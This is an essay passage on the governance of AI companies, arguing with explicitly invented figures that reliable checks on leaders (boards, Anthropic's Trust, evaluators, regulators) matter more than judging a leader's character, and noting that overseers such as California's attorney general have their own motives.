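Suppose one leader lets self-interest distort 10 per cent of her major decisions and another lets it distort 30 per cent. A reliable check stops 80 per cent of the distorted decisions. These invented figures illustrate what happens when a leader can interfere with the check.

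| | Careful leader | Self-interested leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| A check that neither can weaken | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| The self-interested leader weakens it, so that it stops only 20% | 2% | 24% | 22 points |

A check that neither leader can weaken makes the choice between them much less important. If the self-interested leader can weaken it, the choice matters slightly more than with no check, because the careful leader leaves it alone and benefits from it. The public may also be less watchful because people believe somebody is in control.

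The people who need to judge character are therefore mainly those who can't rely on a strong check. A director choosing a chief executive has to predict how the candidate will behave when the board disagrees with her. The critic of Anthropic's Trust was in a similar position. He thought Anthropic was the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but said he based this on his opinion of Amodei and other executives, formed partly from private knowledge, and not on the Trust.

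Employees also need to judge a leader's motives, since their loyalty can decide whether a board's decision stands. The staff who backed Altman in 2023 were in effect vouching for him.

Most other people need to know much less about a leader's motives. A member of the public can ask whether evaluators may publish their findings, and a legislator can require that they may, without forming any opinion of the person in charge. Forum readers who can't appoint or dismiss a leader gain little from debating her motives, unless they are deciding whether to work for her or fund her. A funder of a small research group can usually ask for accounts, dated plans and an outside opinion before paying, and can stop paying later.

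The overseers have motives too. Bonta is an elected official, and suing an unpopular company may win him votes. California also has a reason to be lenient. Investment in AI has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of that investment is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Evaluators want to keep their access, and journalists want a story. When there are several overseers with conflicting interests, the public does not have to find one whose motives are beyond doubt.

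When judging a leader's character is unavoidable, some of the best evidence is how she treats the checks on her power. Directors can see, for instance, whether she punished an employee who helped the evaluators. They can also ask her to give up some power while she is still popular. Amodei could make the promise that the Trust's critic suggested, and publicly tell his staff not to resist if the board dismisses him. He might break the promise, but the directors could then show the staff his own words.
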